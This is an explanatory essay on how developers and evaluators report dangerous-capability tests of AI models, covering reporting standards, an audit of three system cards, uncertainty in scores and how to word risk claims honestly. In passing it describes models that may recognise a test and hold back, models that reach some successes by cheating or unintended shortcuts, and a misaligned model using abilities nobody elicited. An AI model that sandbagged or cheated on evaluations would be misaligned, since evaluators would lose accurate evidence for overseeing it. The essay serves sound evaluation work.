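In OpenAI's list, "budget" means what the model may use. The list has no item for the evaluator's own staff, working days or access, so a report could follow it closely and still omit that the evaluator had only a week. STREAM covers somewhat more. Its checklist includes how hard the evaluator tried to get around safeguards, how long people had to interpret the results before release, and whether they had notable disagreements about them. Neither OpenAI's list nor STREAM's checklist covers whether the developer could edit or block the report.

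STREAM covers only the quality of reporting. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can comply even if the evaluation it describes is highly flawed, as long as it gives readers the information they need to recognize the flaws. The standard also leaves out uplift trials and red teaming, where people attack a model to find weaknesses.

The public comment *NIST benchmark reliability* criticizes the NIST draft's focus on accuracy and recommends making reliability a separate objective. Suppose one model always solves the same 60 of 100 tasks, while another solves each task 60% of the time. Their accuracy is the same, but an attacker who can retry will eventually complete all 100 tasks with the second model and only 60 with the first. The July guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on NIST's draft and adds advice on elicitation,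 but excludes the interpretation of results.

Developers sometimes have good security reasons for leaving details out. STREAM allows this if an independent party sees the details and vouches for them in the report. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* reserves in-depth methods and full threat models for trusted networks, but places a study's limitations in the public tier. So even the Forum, the industry's own body, considers limitations generally safe to publish.

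### An audit of three system cards

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the system cards (developers' public reports on new models) for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three came out in spring 2025.

At least one card met 16 of the 23 criteria, fully or in part. The counts were lower for individual tests. The o3 card at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The Opus 4 card met at most 11 of 23 for any single test, and the Gemini card met at most 5 of 19.

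No card met the remaining seven criteria, which include giving an example question, describing elicitation in full, and stating what evidence would have led to a different conclusion. Without the elicitation details, readers can't judge whether a low score reflects the model's capability or a weak setup.

Omitting comparisons from a report can matter as much as omitting methods. The Gemini card compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, which made its scores look like steady progress. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison isn't exact, because the experts took a harder version of one test, but it makes the results look considerably more serious.

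The audit has clear limits. All three auditors helped write STREAM, and they accept that others could reasonably score some items differently. They did send their assessments to the companies for comment. The cards they chose were among the most detailed at the time, so the average card was probably worse. The cards also predate STREAM, so the audit can't show how well cards from late 2026 comply. Reed and colleagues have the impression that reporting has become more detailed over time.

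### Why one interval misleads

Model K exploited 18 of 40 small programs, or 45%, with a 95% interval from 31% to 60%. The interval accounts for chance in which 40 programs the evaluator picked, but not for the choice of harness or the decision to accept four successes in which K may have used an unintended shortcut. To see how much those choices affect the result, the evaluator could repeat the test with a second harness that includes a debugger, then score both sets of runs twice, once accepting suspected shortcuts and once rejecting them.

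| Harness | Disputed successes rejected | Disputed successes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 35% (22–50%) | 45% (31–60%) |
| With debugger | 48% (33–63%) | 60% (45–74%) |

The four scores run from 35% to 60%, and their intervals together run from 22% to 74%. An evaluator who published only "45%, interval 31% to 60%" would make readers far too confident in the result. The 22% to 74% range isn't a 95% interval, because nobody has worked out how likely each harness or scoring rule is to be the right one. Publishing the table is clearer than merging everything into one number. METR did something similar for GPT-5.6 Sol when it gave a separate time horizon for each way of scoring cheating.

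Some uncertainties have no number at all, and the evaluator has to write them down. For Model K, the list might be:

1. The tested version is the same as the released one. The evaluator couldn't check this, and later training could have moved the score either way.
2. K didn't recognise the test and hold back. A search of the logs found no sign of this, but if it happened, the scores are too low.
3. The planted flaws weren't in K's training data. Nobody checked, and if they were, the scores are too high.

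Giving the direction of each possible error helps readers more than a general warning that "results may vary".

A test's format can hide a difference between models. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test measures whether models can find the problems in laboratory procedures. The o3 card reported results from a version with one correct choice per question, on which both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. When SecureBio later required models to pick out every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier version may have reached their ceiling. A reader of the card would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this task, and a confidence interval around 59% would not have corrected this mistake.

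Even the sampling interval depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. Executive Gov reports that another NIST document, AI 800-3, distinguishes accuracy on the benchmark itself from accuracy on similar questions in general, and that the two need different calculations. Suppose a model answers the same 90 of 100 questions correctly on every run. Its accuracy on those questions is 90%, with no observed variation between runs. The estimate of its accuracy on similar new questions has a standard error of 3 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 84% to 96%. CAISI used results from 22 AI models to show that more elaborate statistical models can often measure this uncertainty more precisely, but those methods can't account for the effect of a harness that nobody tested.

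### Can a test show that a capability is missing?

Stating assumptions matters most when a report claims that a model can't do something. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) examines safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe. These arguments often rely on the premises that a model probably can't cause harm through a capability it didn't show in tests, and that evaluators will see weaker "precursor" abilities before dangerous ones appear. Both premises depend on assumptions about testing. In an earlier paper, Barnett and Thiergart argued that developers should state and justify each of these assumptions.

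Some researchers argue that evaluations can set a lower bound on capability, but that current methods cannot set an upper bound because nobody has a principled way to tell when elicitation is complete. On the CyberSecEval 2 test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of cases of a common memory flaw. A new harness from Project Naptime raised this to 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. A model might also have most of the skills needed for an attack and learn the missing one from material in its context window.

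The premise about warning signs has a different weakness, which is that a dangerous ability might appear soon after its precursor, or at the same time if one improvement causes both. A reassuring report about today's model therefore gives limited evidence about the next one.

Barnett and Thiergart make a partial exception for misuse. Evaluators only have to find what attackers could get out of a model, not everything it could do. A team with advantages attackers lack, such as fine-tuning and a version without safety training, could in principle support a claim that misuse risk is low. Those advantages disappear if the model's weights are public or stolen. They also don't help with a misaligned model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human had managed to elicit.

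STREAM treats negative results as more informative. In one of its invented examples, the evaluator decides in advance that a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test will be strong evidence against expert-level laboratory skills. Novice science students score 60%, and the test is probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work, so a model that scores lower probably can't help with that work.

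Barnett and Thiergart could rightly reply that a faulty harness would produce the same low score, but evaluators can look for such faults, and the gains from better elicitation are often far smaller than in the Naptime case. METR's improvements to GPT-4's harness in 2024 added 8 points to the model's score. A negative result from a test with high detection power can make a capability unlikely without proving that it is absent. So Barnett and Thiergart seem right that there is no guaranteed upper bound on capability, but too pessimistic if they mean that failures can never be strong evidence. Their case for declaring assumptions still holds either way, because the estimate of detection power is an assumption that readers need to see.

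They also say that successes conclusively establish a capability, which is a little too confident. Some successes come from cheating, as METR found with GPT-5.4.

### Words or probabilities

Evaluators also disagree about whether to express a conclusion as a word or a number. METR, for example, agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low. Without a number, a reader could take "low" to mean one chance in a hundred or one in a million, so two reviewers could endorse the same conclusion while their estimates differ by a factor of ten thousand.

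A number would expose that disagreement, and a decision-maker could weigh the number against the burden of precautions. Numbers also let others check an evaluator's record. If an evaluator gives many predictions a probability of 10%, about a tenth of them should come true. This check works for smaller predictions, such as whether the next model will pass a certain test, but not for a single catastrophe. STREAM asks for predictions about near-term performance.

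One reason to report risk in words rather than numbers is that a number may not come from a calculation. An evaluator who writes "3%" after reading logs and talking to colleagues has made a judgement, but readers may mistake it for a measurement and quote it without its assumptions. A figure for total risk also covers only the dangers somebody thought of, and Barnett and Thiergart expect evaluators to overlook some. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may have good reasons to prefer an overall judgement to fixed thresholds, because it is still unclear how much weight each kind of evidence deserves.

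For a narrow claim about a test, an evaluator can avoid part of this problem by reporting how much the result should change a reader's mind. In the earlier example, where the test had a detection power of 60% and a 5% rate of false positives, a negative result multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by

(1 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.05) ≈ 0.42

Readers can apply this factor to their own starting odds, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose a starting point for them.

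For a broad risk rating, it seems best to give a word, a rough probability range labelled as a judgement, and the evidence that would change the rating. "Unlikely, in our judgement between 5% and 20%" is as honest as "unlikely" and much harder to misread. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers publish beforehand an indicative set of results that would signal a substantially higher risk. This would make even a purely verbal rating easier to challenge.

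### Acting on "cannot rule out"

Developers have to decide how to handle a model even when tests don't settle what it can do. OpenAI treated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cyber capability as a precaution, without a clear result showing that it had reached that level. The label reflects that decision, so citing it as a measurement of the model's capability overstates the evidence.

Precautions can also do harm. Filters and restricted access can block security staff who want to find flaws in their own systems, and delays can keep a useful product from everyone. If developers warn about every model, people may stop taking the warnings seriously. But if developers wait for confirmation that a model has a dangerous capability, attackers may use it first. This risk is greatest for a model with public weights, because the developer usually can't take the release back.

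A simple model makes the trade-off clearer. Let *q* be the probability that the model has the capability, *C* the cost of the precautions, and *L* the harm they would prevent if the capability is real. Precautions are worth taking when

*q* × *L* > *C*, or *q* > *C*/*L*

If the harm prevented would be 20 times the cost, the threshold is 5%. Precautions would then be justified after a weak negative test that leaves the probability at 15%, but not after a thorough investigation that lowers it to 2%. *C* and *L* are often rough guesses, but the model shows that precautions can be reasonable even when the capability is probably absent.

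It also shows why "cannot rule out" is too weak to serve as a rule by itself. If Barnett and Thiergart are right that no evaluation can set an upper bound, nobody can strictly rule a capability out, and the phrase would justify the same precautions for every model. A report should include roughly how likely the capability seems and what further test could settle the matter. Reversible precautions are often the best choice while that test is under way. For example, a developer can restrict the riskiest cyber functions for two months and then lift the restriction if a stronger test finds nothing. The report should give the review date, since temporary restrictions can otherwise last for years without anyone checking whether they are still needed.

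### Rewriting a misleading sentence

Suppose the developer of Model K summarises the ten-day test like this:

> Independent testing shows that Model K can't carry out serious cyberattacks.

The evaluator tried one harness and one budget on the company networks, so "can't" goes well beyond the evidence. The sentence also leaves out the attacks that worked and the systems that nobody tested. An honest version is longer:

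> We tested a pre-release version of Model K for ten days with ordinary customer access. It exploited planted flaws in 35% to 60% of 40 small programs, depending on the harness and scoring. It took over none of 20 simulated company networks, with 10 million tokens for each. We don't know whether more tokens, better tools or fine-tuning would change these results. We got no usable result for phones, and we didn't test factory equipment.

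The sampling intervals and the list of assumptions can follow in the next paragraph. The 0 successes in 20 network attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14% on similar networks in the same setup. An editor with room for only one line could write "Model K exploited small programs but no company networks in a limited ten-day test." This is incomplete, but it is not a claim that the model lacks an ability.
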